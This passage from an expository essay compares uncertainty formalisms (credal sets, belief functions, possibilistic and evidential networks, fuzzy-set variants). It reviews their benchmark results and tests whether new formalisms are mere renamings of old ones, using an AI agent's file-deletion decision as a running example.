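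The training target starts from relative likelihood. Each setting of the network's weights gets a possibility based on how well it fits the data compared with the best-fitting setting. A prediction p for an image is as possible as the best-fitting weights that would produce it. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so Ni and colleagues assume that such a network could fit any one training image differently without fitting the others worse. The possibility of p is then the probability that p assigns to the correct label. Training uses a simple formula to find the distribution whose possibility most exceeds this target, then lowers that possibility. A further penalty adds up the squares of αₖ for the incorrect labels.

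The assumption lets training use little compute, but it also removes much of the connection between the network's output and ignorance, because the target for each training image depends only on that image's label and would be the same with 100 training images as with 50,000. Any extra ignorance in the output for unfamiliar images has to come from how the network generalises and from the penalty.

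Evidential deep learning uses the same kind of output but treats the αs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. The method draws on the theory of belief functions, but its result is an additive second-order probability, like the prior over unknown chances in the coin example.

### What the tests found

Most of the experiments test whether a network is less sure about unfamiliar images than about the kind it was trained on. A common measure is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher ignorance score than a random familiar one. A result of 50% is no better than guessing.

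When Manchingal and colleagues trained the random-set network on CIFAR-10 and showed it photographs of house numbers, it scored 94.9% by this measure, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 93.8%. With ImageNet as the training set and images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers as the test, the scores were 60.4% and 55.4%. The random-set network was also slightly more accurate than the ensemble, at 93.5% against 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.9% against 78.8% on ImageNet. Its calibration error was about the same as the ensemble's on CIFAR-10 and lower on ImageNet (0.14 against 0.19).

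In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, running 23 methods under one protocol. Some of the researchers had helped design one of the credal methods. The table gives a few of their results. The "skipping" column gives a network's average accuracy as it skips more and more of the images it is least sure about.

| Method | ImageNet, skipping | ImageNet, similar unfamiliar images | ImageNet, very different images | CIFAR-10, very different images |
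|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 91.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Evidential network | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 89.0 |

The credal wrapper was better than the ensemble at spotting unfamiliar images, but no better at deciding which images to skip or choosing which new images people should label for further training.

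### Does the formalism deserve the credit?

The credal wrapper gives the cleanest comparison because it uses the same networks as the deep ensemble. It adds no information and differs only in its formula for summarising how much the networks disagree. Someone who thinks of the networks as samples from a probability distribution could use that formula too.

The choice of uncertainty formula can affect results more than the choice between probabilities and a non-additive method. Hofman and colleagues tested one deep ensemble on telling CIFAR-10 images from those of a related collection, CIFAR-100, using three standard formulas for probabilities. An entropy formula scored 90.1%, a formula based on squared differences 89.3%, and one that counts only disagreement about the top label 79.9%. By comparison, the credal wrapper's advantage over the ensemble in the table is about 1 to 2.5 points.

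Wang and colleagues included a control that separates training from output. They trained an ensemble by their method but scored it in the ordinary way. With 20 networks and the same two collections of images, the results were:

| Training | Ordinary ensemble score | Credal score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Extra weight on hard images | 91.6 | 92.5 |

Each change adds about a point. Their method also raised accuracy from 95.7% to 96.4% and cut the calibration error from 0.005 to 0.004. But those figures come from averaging the members back into one distribution, which doesn't use the credal set, so the improvements are due entirely to the training.

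The random-set network's gains also remain after conversion. Its accuracy and the detection scores above come from the single probability distribution that the even split produces. These gains are useful in practice, but they don't show that the agent's final beliefs should be non-additive. An ordinary classifier that learned to recognise groups of labels as an extra training task might do just as well, and the experiment didn't include one.

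The comparison was also not entirely even. Manchingal and colleagues trained every method for the same number of rounds and chose not to tune the other methods separately, but they tried different numbers of groups for their own network and used the number that worked best. When Ni and colleagues tested the random-set method with other network designs, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 68.6%, well below an ensemble's 75.5%.

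The possibilistic network had mixed results against ensembles. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 70.9%, below the ensemble's 75.5%, but on images of 200 bird species it reached 56.0%, above the 52.6% of an ensemble of ten networks. Ni and colleagues tuned the rival methods for the bird test, so poorly tuned baselines don't explain that lead. The penalty on incorrect labels explains much of it. Without the penalty, accuracy on birds fell to 49.6%, and the average score for detecting unfamiliar images (on a different scale from the one above) fell from 72 to 54.

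Speed is a stronger argument for these single-network methods. A round of training took the possibilistic network 37 seconds, against 36 for a standard one, and predictions took equally long. An ensemble of ten needs roughly ten times as much training. Manchingal and colleagues report a larger gap, with 1.9 milliseconds per image for their network and 13 seconds for an ensemble of five. But running five networks should take about five times as long as running one, not 7,000 times, so the gap must also have another cause. Credal sets can require extra computation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a five-network ensemble made its predictions for the test images in 2 seconds, but computing the entropy scores took nearly 2 minutes.

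### Evidential networks and real ignorance

An ignorance score should fall as a network is trained on more data. Ni and colleagues trained evidential networks on growing portions of CIFAR-100 and found that the networks' ignorance scores sometimes rose instead, while the possibilistic network's score fell steadily. This is only weak evidence for the possibilistic network, since many arbitrary scores would also fall with more data.

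A stricter test compares a network's stated ignorance with how much its predictions would vary if researchers repeatedly collected new training data and retrained it. This variation shows how uncertain the data leave the answer. Juergens and colleagues used this variation as a reference in 2024 and found that the confidence bounds of evidential networks differed substantially from it, according to Wang and colleagues.

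This is probably because each training image comes with a correct label but not with a correct degree of ignorance. The loss can reward a network for putting probability on the right label, but it can't measure whether the network should have been unsure. Scoring ranges poses a similar problem, since no ordinary score rewards an honest range. The designer has to add something that favours caution, and how much ignorance the network reports then depends on the strength of that addition.

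Evidential networks can still be useful for sorting images. In the results Ni and colleagues collected, one later variant detected house numbers better than an ensemble did, although the original method does worse than a single ordinary network in Hofman and colleagues' table. Sorting only requires that unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones. An agent deciding whether it knows enough to delete a file also needs the size of the score to be meaningful.

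### How large is a credal set?

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the ignorance that a credal set represents. One popular measure is the entropy gap, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, but it can differ greatly for ranges of equal width. In the shared-folder example, the probability that the user authorised deletion is between 0 and 0.2. The entropy of a yes-or-no question runs from 0 to 0.72 bits over that range, so the gap is 0.72. If the range were 0.4 to 0.6, the entropy would stay between 0.97 and 1, and the gap would be only 0.03. By this measure, the agent would be about 25 times as ignorant in the first case as in the second.

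*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* criticises the entropy gap for lacking a clear meaning and proposes half the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set. For both ranges above, that is 0.1. An older measure, named after Ralph Hartley, multiplies the mass on each group of labels by the logarithm of the group's size, then adds up the results. It also gives the two ranges the same value, but the number of groups it sums over doubles with every extra label.

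On 59 datasets with at most ten labels, the researchers had classifiers skip the cases with the highest scores. Average accuracy on the rest was 79.5% with the entropy gap, 86.8% with the distance and 87.1% with Hartley's measure. The distance took a few thousandths of a second to compute per dataset, while the other two took about 9 seconds. Measures of total uncertainty, which include chance as well as ignorance, did better, at over 88%. Someone who only wants to know when a classifier is likely to be wrong may not need to separate ignorance from chance.

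An exaggerated credal set can even do better on detection tests. Wang and colleagues compared the set of all weighted averages of their networks' predictions with a looser set, which contains every distribution that keeps each label's probability between the networks' lowest and highest predictions. The looser set includes distributions that no weighted average of the predictions can produce, yet it detected unfamiliar images slightly better in every comparison. It raised the uncertainty scores for unfamiliar images more than those for familiar ones, and the test measures only how well the scores separate the two groups.

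### Do the sets contain the truth?

Some image datasets have labels from many people, which allows a more direct test. If 9 of 15 experts chose one label for an image and the other 6 chose another, a good credal set should contain the distribution that assigns those labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Hofman and colleagues ran this test on three credal methods, each using ten networks.

On microscope images of mouse bone, the sets contained the experts' distribution for only 2% to 5% of images. The test is harsh, because with about 15 votes per image the experts' distribution is a rough estimate. But the networks' average prediction was also far off, with about 22 percentage points of probability on the wrong labels, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the failures. On magnetic resonance scans graded for quality, one method's sets contained the experts' distribution 83% of the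 time, but with ranges averaging 67 percentage points wide. The other two methods had much narrower ranges and contained the distribution about a quarter of the time.

These sets show only where the trained networks disagree. If all ten make the same mistake, the range is narrow and wrong. An agent that reported "between 0.85 and 0.9" on this basis would give its user false confidence, perhaps more than a plain 0.87 would, because a range looks as if it already allows for error.

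Non-additive methods can also have trouble with real changes of setting. Credal deep ensembles, an earlier method, learn upper and lower probabilities directly. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them promising and says they detect unfamiliar images better than standard ensembles. Wang and colleagues tested them on tissue slides from hospitals whose scanners were not represented in the training data. When the ensembles skipped the slides they were least sure about, their accuracy on the rest went down.

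Set-valued answers do better when they are sets of labels and the guarantee is about how often the sets contain the right label. Hofman and colleagues used conformal prediction to produce sets that contained a randomly chosen expert's label for about 90% of the mouse-bone images, as intended. For at least a fifth of the images, however, the set covered less than 90% of the experts' votes.

### Language models

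Ni and colleagues also applied their method to Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. They trained it further on multiple-choice science questions and tested whether its confidence was lower on questions from other collections.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detecting questions from ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.1 | 11.3 | 53.3 |
| Ensemble | 88.5 | 8.9 | 54.1 |
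| Best evidential method | 88.7 | 2.3 | 94.3 |
| Possibilistic method | 89.5 | 3.1 | 95.1 |

The possibilistic method improved calibration substantially, reducing the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from about 11 percentage points with standard training to 3. But the best-calibrated method was an evidential one, which is additive. The comparison also leaves out the simplest remedy, keeping the standard model and rescaling its confidence afterwards using questions with known answers. The lead in accuracy is about seven questions in the 500-question test.

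The detection result is harder to interpret. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and a model trained on science questions can presumably answer many of them. A model that assigns high uncertainty to all of them detects that they come from a different source, but it would be more useful to users if it assigned high uncertainty only to the ones it gets wrong.

The large gap between the ensemble and the other methods may be partly due to how people build ensembles of large models. Members that share most of their weights tend to make the same mistakes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes a 2025 finding by Kirsch that this sharing can make an ensemble's apparent ignorance collapse, as if it had far fewer members.

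Softmax makes the probabilities of the listed answers in a multiple-choice test add up to 1. Nothing ensures this when an assistant states its confidence in words. It might say in one conversation that it is 70% sure the user wants the file moved, and in another that it is 50% sure the user doesn't. A developer can check for this by asking separately about a claim and its negation, or about a whole and its parts, such as "b or c", "b" and "c".

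If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, a theorem by Predd and colleagues guarantees that correcting them to the nearest pair that does, here 0.6 and 0.4, will lower the Brier penalty a little. But the gain depends only on the size of the inconsistency. A model that gives 0.95 and 0.05 is already coherent, so the correction does nothing for it, even if the claims it rates at 0.95 are true only half the time. Calibrating the model requires evidence about its past answers.

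The correction also makes sense only if both numbers are estimates of the truth, not degrees of support. A developer therefore has to decide what the numbers mean before testing whether they add up.

Language models can also use belief functions internally. Manchingal adapted Llama 2, another model from 2023, to produce a belief function over the words or parts of words it might write next. The model then converts this to a single distribution and picks the next piece of text from it. A developer can use the undivided weight to see how unsure the model was at each step, but this uncertainty doesn't appear in the finished sentence.

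A more common method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question from a model, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. Hofman and colleagues cut the time needed to generate 20 answers with a small Gemma 4 model from 66 seconds to 10, which makes the method more practical for an agent at work. If the model interprets "sort out" as "move the file" in 12 of 20 answers and "rename it" in the other 8, the agent has a good reason to ask the user. If the interpretation is "move" in all 20, the entropy is 0 and the agent seems to have no reason to ask, even though the undated note supports moving the file no more than before. The agreement may show only that the model tends to interpret the phrase that way.

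## How can a new formalism be told from an old one under a new name?

Evidential networks take their vocabulary from the theory of belief functions, but they output an ordinary second-order probability. Names are even more misleading in the literature on fuzzy sets, where researchers have proposed dozens of supposedly new ways to represent uncertainty. Anyone choosing among them for an AI agent needs to know which can express something the others can't.

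### From one degree to nine

An ordinary fuzzy set gives each thing a single membership degree. *L-Fuzzy Sets and Isomorphic Lattices* (Klement and Mesiar, 2018) cites a survey that lists 21 variants, many of which replace the single degree with several numbers. Krassimir Atanassov's "intuitionistic" fuzzy sets, introduced in 1983, give each thing one degree for membership and another for non-membership. Florentin Smarandache's neutrosophic sets use three, for truth, indeterminacy and falsity.

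Plithogenic sets also record how far the values of an attribute conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey of Set-Theoretic Concepts* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants a house in the city. One house fits "urban" to degree 0.9, "suburban" to 0.4 and "rural" to 0.1. The buyer also judges that "urban" conflicts with "suburban" to degree 0.3 and with "rural" to 0.8.

The same survey catalogues neutrosophic sets with four to nine degrees. Other researchers extend the list to other mathematical objects. *A Dynamic Survey of Fuzzy, Intuitionistic Fuzzy, Neutrosophic, Plithogenic, and Extensional Sets* (2026) tabulates four versions each of relations, functions, graphs, topologies and numbers. *Advancing Uncertain Combinatorics through Graphization, Hyperization, and Uncertainization* (2024) sets out a procedure that starts with any mathematical structure, replaces yes-or-no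 membership with a degree, then adds a degree of non-membership, one of indeterminacy, and finally attributes and contradictions. It also allows degrees below 0 or above 1.

Anyone can follow these steps without having a problem that the result would help solve. Klement and Mesiar describe how to continue one such series to any number of degrees, but doubt whether the results would model anything real.

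### Pairs, intervals and squares

Several of the two-number variants are the same. Suppose a reviewer judges that an email is rude to degree 0.5 and not rude to degree 0.2. In an intuitionistic fuzzy set, this is the pair (0.5, 0.2). The two degrees may add up to at most 1, and the remaining 0.3 is undecided. In an interval-valued fuzzy set, the email is rude to a degree between 0.5 and 0.8. In general, the pair (x, y) becomes the interval from x to 1 − y, and anyone with the interval can recover the pair.

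"Pythagorean" fuzzy sets, from 2013, require the squares of the two degrees to add up to at most 1. Squaring both degrees turns any Pythagorean pair into an intuitionistic pair, and every intuitionistic pair comes from exactly one Pythagorean pair in this way. For example, the Pythagorean pair (0.8, 0.6) is not an intuitionistic pair, since its degrees add up to 1.4, but squaring them gives (0.64, 0.36), which is.

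The translations also preserve the usual operations. For example, "and" combines two pairs by taking the smaller membership degree and the larger non-membership degree, while it combines two intervals by taking the smaller lower end and the smaller upper end.

| Description | Intuitionistic pair | Interval | Pythagorean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 to 0.8 | (0.71, 0.45) |
| long | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 to 0.7 | (0.77, 0.55) |
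| rude and long | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 to 0.7 | (0.71, 0.55) |
| rude or long | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 to 0.8 | (0.77, 0.45) |
| not rude | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.2 to 0.5 | (0.45, 0.71) |

In each row, the three entries are translations of each other, so the three formalisms are isomorphic. Klement and Mesiar conclude that a theorem about one is also a theorem about the others, and they call the name "Pythagorean" superfluous and misleading. The interval version came first, in the mid-1970s.

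They also object to the name "intuitionistic". Atanassov chose it because "A or not-A" need not be completely true in his theory, as in intuitionistic logic, but the same holds in Zadeh's original fuzzy sets. Negating a pair swaps its two numbers, so negating it twice restores the original pair. Not-not-A therefore always equals A, which is not a law of intuitionistic logic.

An isomorphism covers only the operations someone has checked. For example, the average of the Pythagorean pairs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) is (0.7, 0.7), which translates, by squaring, to (0.49, 0.49). Translating first and then averaging gives (0.5, 0.5). The Pythagorean counterpart of a plain average is the square root of the average square, so two analysts who take plain averages, one in each formalism, will get slightly different answers. At most one of them is using the right scale, and we can't tell which from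 the formalisms' names.

### The same pair with a different meaning

Klement and Mesiar add that isomorphic structures can both be worth having if they mean different things. For example, a pair of real numbers can represent a point on a map or a complex number. People often need different operations when the meanings differ.

In the shared folder example, the evidence supports deletion (a) to degree 0 and its negation to degree 0.8. Belief functions and intuitionistic fuzzy sets can both write this as the pair (0, 0.8), which corresponds to the interval from 0 to 0.2, the same bounds on deletion as in the first section. But (b) and (c) both have the pair (0, 0), because the evidence supports neither them nor their negations. The fuzzy rule for "or" therefore gives "b or c" the pair (0, 0), when it should be (0.8, 0). Of the two theories, only belief functions can represent what the agent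 knows about all three propositions.

### When three degrees differ

Some three-number formalisms look similar but really are different. Picture fuzzy sets, for instance, grew out of a voting example in which people vote for a candidate, vote against, abstain or stay away. The triple (0.2, 0.5, 0) means 20% in favour, 50% abstaining and nobody against. The usual ordering compares votes for and against first and uses abstentions only to break ties, so it ranks (0.3, 0, 0) above (0.2, 0.5, 0).

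Another formalism uses three degrees in increasing order. An obvious translation takes the share in favour as the first number, that share plus the abstentions as the second, and 1 minus the share against as the third. The two candidates' results become (0.2, 0.7, 1) and (0.3, 0.3, 1). Every increasing triple comes from exactly one voting result, so no information is lost. But this formalism compares triples number by number, so neither candidate now ranks higher. Klement and Mesiar report a proof that no other translation would preserve the order either, so the two formalisms become isomorphic only if one of them adopts a different ordering.

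Neutrosophic sets are a simpler case. Their three degrees can each take any value from 0 to 1, and two neutrosophic sets are compared degree by degree. Reversing the scale of one degree turns this into the ordinary comparison of three numbers, so neutrosophic sets are ordered in the same way as triples of fuzzy sets.

### Atanassov's four requirements

Atanassov, Vassilev and Atanassova (2025), in *Intuitionistic fuzzy sets and some of their so-called extensions*, propose four requirements for a worthwhile extension:

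- Correctness: the definition is precise and consistent.
- Conservativity: the new concept agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new results, insights or applications.
- Naturalness: it follows from a clear principle and fits well with existing theory.

Several of the formalisms they criticize are clearly not new. "Vague sets" are intuitionistic fuzzy sets with different symbols, and so are "bifuzzy sets", a name proposed 12 years later. "Variable fuzzy sets" require the two degrees to add up to exactly 1, which makes the second degree redundant and leaves an ordinary fuzzy set.

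Correctness has also been a problem in applied work. Retraction Watch's *author objects to irrelevant reviewers as journal retracts four papers* (2022) reports that *Scientific Reports* retracted four papers by one researcher. The notice for a paper on neutrosophic statistics cited unclear terms and poorly justified inferences, while the researcher said that the reviewers didn't understand a new field. Haq's *A Critique on Neutrosophic Estimators of Finite Population Mean Using Interval-Valued Data* (2026) uses simulations to show that published neutrosophic bounds on estimation errors are often inaccurate. The statistician Woodall has urged colleagues to keep these methods out of their field. Defenders reply that the methods cover kinds of indeterminacy that intervals can't represent. Even if they do, the published bounds would still often be inaccurate for interval data.

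The other requirements are harder to apply. Naturalness is partly a matter of taste, as Atanassov and colleagues acknowledge. Fruitfulness can be deceptive, because someone who renames an old structure can prove many "new" theorems that are translations of known ones.

Atanassov is also defending his own theory. He and his colleagues accept that the older interval-valued fuzzy sets are equivalent to his intuitionistic fuzzy sets. They say his sets have distinctive operators, but Klement and Mesiar's translation turns any operator on pairs into one on intervals. Atanassov deserves credit for finding useful operators, but someone who had only renamed an old theory could defend it the same way.

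### Two translations that fail

Atanassov and colleagues try to show that other formalisms add nothing by translating them into intuitionistic fuzzy sets, or into a version that uses intervals for the degrees of membership and non-membership. Some of these translations don't prove that.

One concerns "bipolar" sets, which include a degree p from 0 to 1 for how well a thing fits a property and a degree from 0 to −1 for how well it fits an opposing property. Write n for the second degree without its minus sign. The translation is

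(p, n) → (p/(1 + n), n/(1 + p)).

Atanassov and colleagues call this a bijection, meaning that every intuitionistic pair comes from exactly one p and n. But to get (0.75, 0.25), we would need p = 0.75(1 + n) and n = 0.25(1 + p), which gives p = 15/13, above the maximum of 1. The proof shows that the translation always produces an intuitionistic pair, but not that it can produce all of them. It reaches only three of the pairs that add up to 1, which represent ordinary fuzzy degrees: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1).

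The translation misses some pairs, which wouldn't matter if the aim were only to fit bipolar sets inside the older theory. But it also changes how things compare. Suppose one thing ranks above another if it fits the property better and the opposing property less well. Then neither (0.5, 1) nor (0.45, 0) ranks above the other, because the first pair has the higher number in both positions. Their translations are (0.25, 0.67) and (0.45, 0), and the second now ranks above the first.

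The other failure concerns neutrosophic sets. Atanassov and colleagues divide each of the three degrees by their total, so that they add up to 1. This turns both (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). In neutrosophic theory, a total below 1 represents incomplete information and a total above 1 represents contradictory information, so the translation loses the main distinction that the third degree was supposed to allow. Another version they offer divides by the highest degrees found anywhere in the set, but it can't distinguish a set from one in which every degree is twice as large.

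A translation shows that a formalism adds nothing only if it keeps different states different and also preserves their order and the operations on them. Keeping states different isn't enough, because we can pack two decimals into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. By that standard, any formalism with two degrees would be an ordinary fuzzy set. But the packed numbers are useless for reasoning, because taking the smaller of two of them doesn't always give the smaller first degree and the smaller second degree.

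### Claims in the other direction

*Neutrosophic Set is a Generalization of Intuitionistic Fuzzy Set* (2019) makes the opposite claim in its title. The obvious way to support that claim is to treat the undecided part of an intuitionistic pair as indeterminacy. The email that is rude to degree (0.5, 0.2) then has truth 0.5, indeterminacy 0.3 and falsity 0.2, and "long" has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

This keeps different pairs different, but it doesn't preserve "and". As an intuitionistic pair, "rude and long" is (0.5, 0.3), with 0.2 undecided. Under the two neutrosophic orderings that Klement and Mesiar describe, its indeterminacy is either the smaller or the larger of 0.3 and 0.1, not 0.2. The operations do carry over if we always set indeterminacy to 0, but then the third degree adds no information.

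In a simpler case, C. Ardil proposed a "Neutral Set" in 2026, with degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Smarandache (2026) objected in *The Neutral Set as a Re-Notation of the Single-Valued Neutrosophic Set* that this is a neutrosophic set with μ, η and ν in place of T, I and F. Both definitions require the three degrees to add up to at most 3, which excludes nothing because each degree is at most 1. Both also distinguish incomplete, complete and contradictory information in the same way. The translation changes only the letters, so it preserves everything. Ardil requires the three degrees to be independent, but neutrosophic sets already allow that.

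Smarandache is right about the Neutral Set, but the same argument counts against neutrosophic sets. In 1967 Joseph Goguen had already defined fuzzy sets whose degrees could come from any set, so a degree could be a list of three numbers. His definition also covers the "uncertain sets" in Fujita and Smarandache's survey, whose degrees can be lists of any fixed length.

Smarandache accepts that a restated theory can still be new if it has different operations or a different meaning. The best defence of neutrosophic sets is therefore that they separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence. This distinction can matter, as with the two doctors who disagreed about a tumour. However, Smets's version of belief functions already records conflict separately and includes a rule for calculating it.

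### Expressive power

One formalism is more expressive than another if it can distinguish two states of belief that the other must treat as the same. The added expressiveness matters only if the two states lead to different conclusions or choices. For example, attaching a colour to every belief would let a formalism distinguish more states, but that wouldn't matter if the colours never affected a conclusion or choice.

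Credal sets pass this test when compared with lower and upper probabilities. In *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, Halpern and Pucella construct two sets that give every event the same bounds but differ in their expected values. Suppose a gamble pays $1, $2 or $3, depending on which of three outcomes occurs. Alice considers the first three distributions in this table, while Bob considers all four.

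| Distribution | Outcome 1 ($1) | Outcome 2 ($2) | Outcome 3 ($3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 | $2.63 |
| Q | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | $1.75 |
| R | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 | $1.63 |
| S | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | $1.38 |

For both of them, each outcome has a probability between 0 and 5/8, and each pair of outcomes has a probability between 3/8 and 1. Someone offers them $1.50 in place of the gamble. If they follow the maxmin rule, Alice keeps the gamble, because its lowest expected payoff is $1.63. Bob takes the money, because S lowers his lowest expected payoff to $1.38. None of these figures change if we include all the weighted averages of their distributions, as the definition of a credal set usually requires.

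An agent that stored only the bounds couldn't tell whether to choose like Alice or like Bob. Halpern and Pucella prove that this can't happen with probabilities, belief functions or possibility measures, because in those theories the degrees assigned to events determine the expected value of every gamble.

Merging two states can also affect what an agent learns. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, describes a football fan who judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The probability of a win is then between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3.

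Someone who knew only these ranges couldn't rule out probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, even though these contradict the fan's second judgement. If both people then hear that the team didn't lose, the fan should give a win a probability of at least 1/2, but the other person can conclude only that the probability is at least 2/5.

Walley uses examples like this to argue for increasingly general theories. Even the same credal set can represent states of belief that lead to different conclusions. Suppose someone arranges two tosses of a fair coin so that the results either always match or always differ, and you don't know which. You then learn that they matched. The distribution in which they always differ gave a match a probability of 0, so the usual updating rule can't be applied to that distribution. Walley describes two people who have the same credal set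 but accept slightly different bets. After learning that the tosses matched, one gives two heads a probability of exactly 1/2, while the other's range is 0 to 1. Walley therefore prefers to represent belief by the set of bets a person finds desirable.

This is a better way to generalize than adding another degree to a definition, because each step addresses a problem that the simpler theory can't handle. But whether two states behave differently can depend on the decision rule. A set of distributions and the set of all its weighted averages lead to the same behaviour if the agent compares options two at a time by their expected values. Walley says they always do, but they can lead to different behaviour under E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best under some distribution in the set.

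For instance, suppose the folder agent knows that the user authorised either (b) or (c). Moving the file is worth 2 under (b) and −1 under (c), leaving it is worth −1 and 2, and asking is worth 0.6 in both cases. If the agent's set contains only certainty of (b) and certainty of (c), asking is best under neither. Including their averages adds an even split, under which moving and leaving are each worth 0.5 and asking is best. A claim about expressive power should therefore name the decision rule under which the difference affects choices.

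### A test for new formalisms

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any proposed formalism:

1. Does it translate into an older one in a way that keeps different states different and preserves the order and operations?
2. Does it include rules for updating on evidence and for choosing between options?
3. Can people get the numbers from data or from questions with a clear meaning?
4. Is there a case in which an agent that uses it would reach a different conclusion or make a different choice?
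5. Does that difference improve results compared with a well-tuned probabilistic method that has the same information?

The first and fourth questions are about novelty, and the others are about usefulness. The third is easy to overlook. A reviewer asked to rate how indeterminate an email's rudeness is, separately from how true and how false it is that the email is rude, may have no idea what would make the answer 0.4 instead of 0.3. In picture fuzzy sets, the degrees have a clear meaning when they are shares of a vote. But the shares for, against, abstaining and absent always add up to 1, so they are an ordinary probability distribution over four responses.

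The table applies the test to six formalisms. For the rivals of probability, it uses the results from earlier sections. "Not shown" means that the case for the formalism doesn't yet include such a comparison.

| Formalism | Closest older theory | Rules for updating and choosing | Source of the numbers | Different behaviour | Gain over tuned probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitionistic fuzzy sets | Interval-valued fuzzy sets (exact translation) | Not in the definition | Judgements for and against | None | Not shown |
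| Neutrosophic sets | Goguen's fuzzy sets, with three degrees | Not in the definition | No agreed method | Only if a further rule uses the third degree | Not shown |
| Possibility theory | Shackle's potential surprise (exact translation) | Yes, with several ways to update | Likelihoods and imagined repetitions of a study | Can withhold belief from a claim and its negation | Error guarantees without a prior, mixed results in neural networks |
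| Belief functions | Credal sets (same bounds, different updating) | Yes | Reliability of sources | Different bounds after new evidence | Small, and not clearly due to the formalism |
| Evidential networks | Second-order probability (exact translation) | Those of probability | Training without a target for ignorance | None beyond second-order probability | Mixed |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Credal sets, which it extends | Yes | Hypotheses chosen by a designer | Keeps plans that updating each distribution would reverse | Better than a bad prior, no better than the right one |

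The first question can't settle the matter alone, as possibility theory shows. Shackle's potential surprise already provided the same representation, but Martin's way of deriving the degrees from data adds a guarantee against false confidence, which is a gain whatever we call the degrees.

Belief functions, by contrast, are a distinct theory, even though each one can be translated into a credal set with the same bounds. The translation doesn't preserve the updating rule, so the two theories can give different bounds once new evidence arrives, as they did for deletion in the folder. This difference doesn't show that Dempster's rule is the right one for a particular agent.

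nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes the theory's basic objects as generalizations of credal sets. These objects have a scale and an offset that credal sets lack. Only an agent that updates as it goes needs them to keep to its plan, so whether they add anything depends on how the agent is built.

Evidential networks do poorly on novel inputs, but they may still suit a designer who wants a fast, well-calibrated network, as long as nobody takes "evidential" to mean that the network has measured how much evidence it has.

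### Can a new notation be worth having?

A formalism that fails the test of novelty may still make some tasks easier. Arabic numerals stand for the same numbers as Roman numerals, but they make long division much easier. Credal sets and the lower expected values they generate contain the same information, and Walley recommends learning both because some proofs and calculations are much simpler in one form than in the other.

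In Halpern and Pucella's logic, any statement about expected values for belief functions or possibility measures can be rewritten as a statement about the degrees of events. But their method can make the statement exponentially longer, and they don't know of one that gives a shorter result. An engineer could therefore reasonably prefer expected values, even though they add no expressive power.

Intuitionistic pairs might have a similar advantage when people supply the numbers, because a reviewer may find it easier to state the case for and the case against than to name the two ends of an interval. A researcher could test this by having two groups judge the same emails, each group using one format, and comparing how consistent their answers are. A new theorem about pairs wouldn't be evidence for it, because the claim is about people.

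Renaming also leads researchers to prove results again and leaves readers to work out which of several literatures already contains the answer. It can cause software errors too. For example, the pair (0.6, 0.3) is acceptable as both an intuitionistic and a Pythagorean pair, but it means a degree between 0.6 and 0.7 under the first reading and between 0.36 and 0.91 under the second. If one program sends the pair and another reads it on the wrong scale, neither will detect an error, so it is safer to send the interval.
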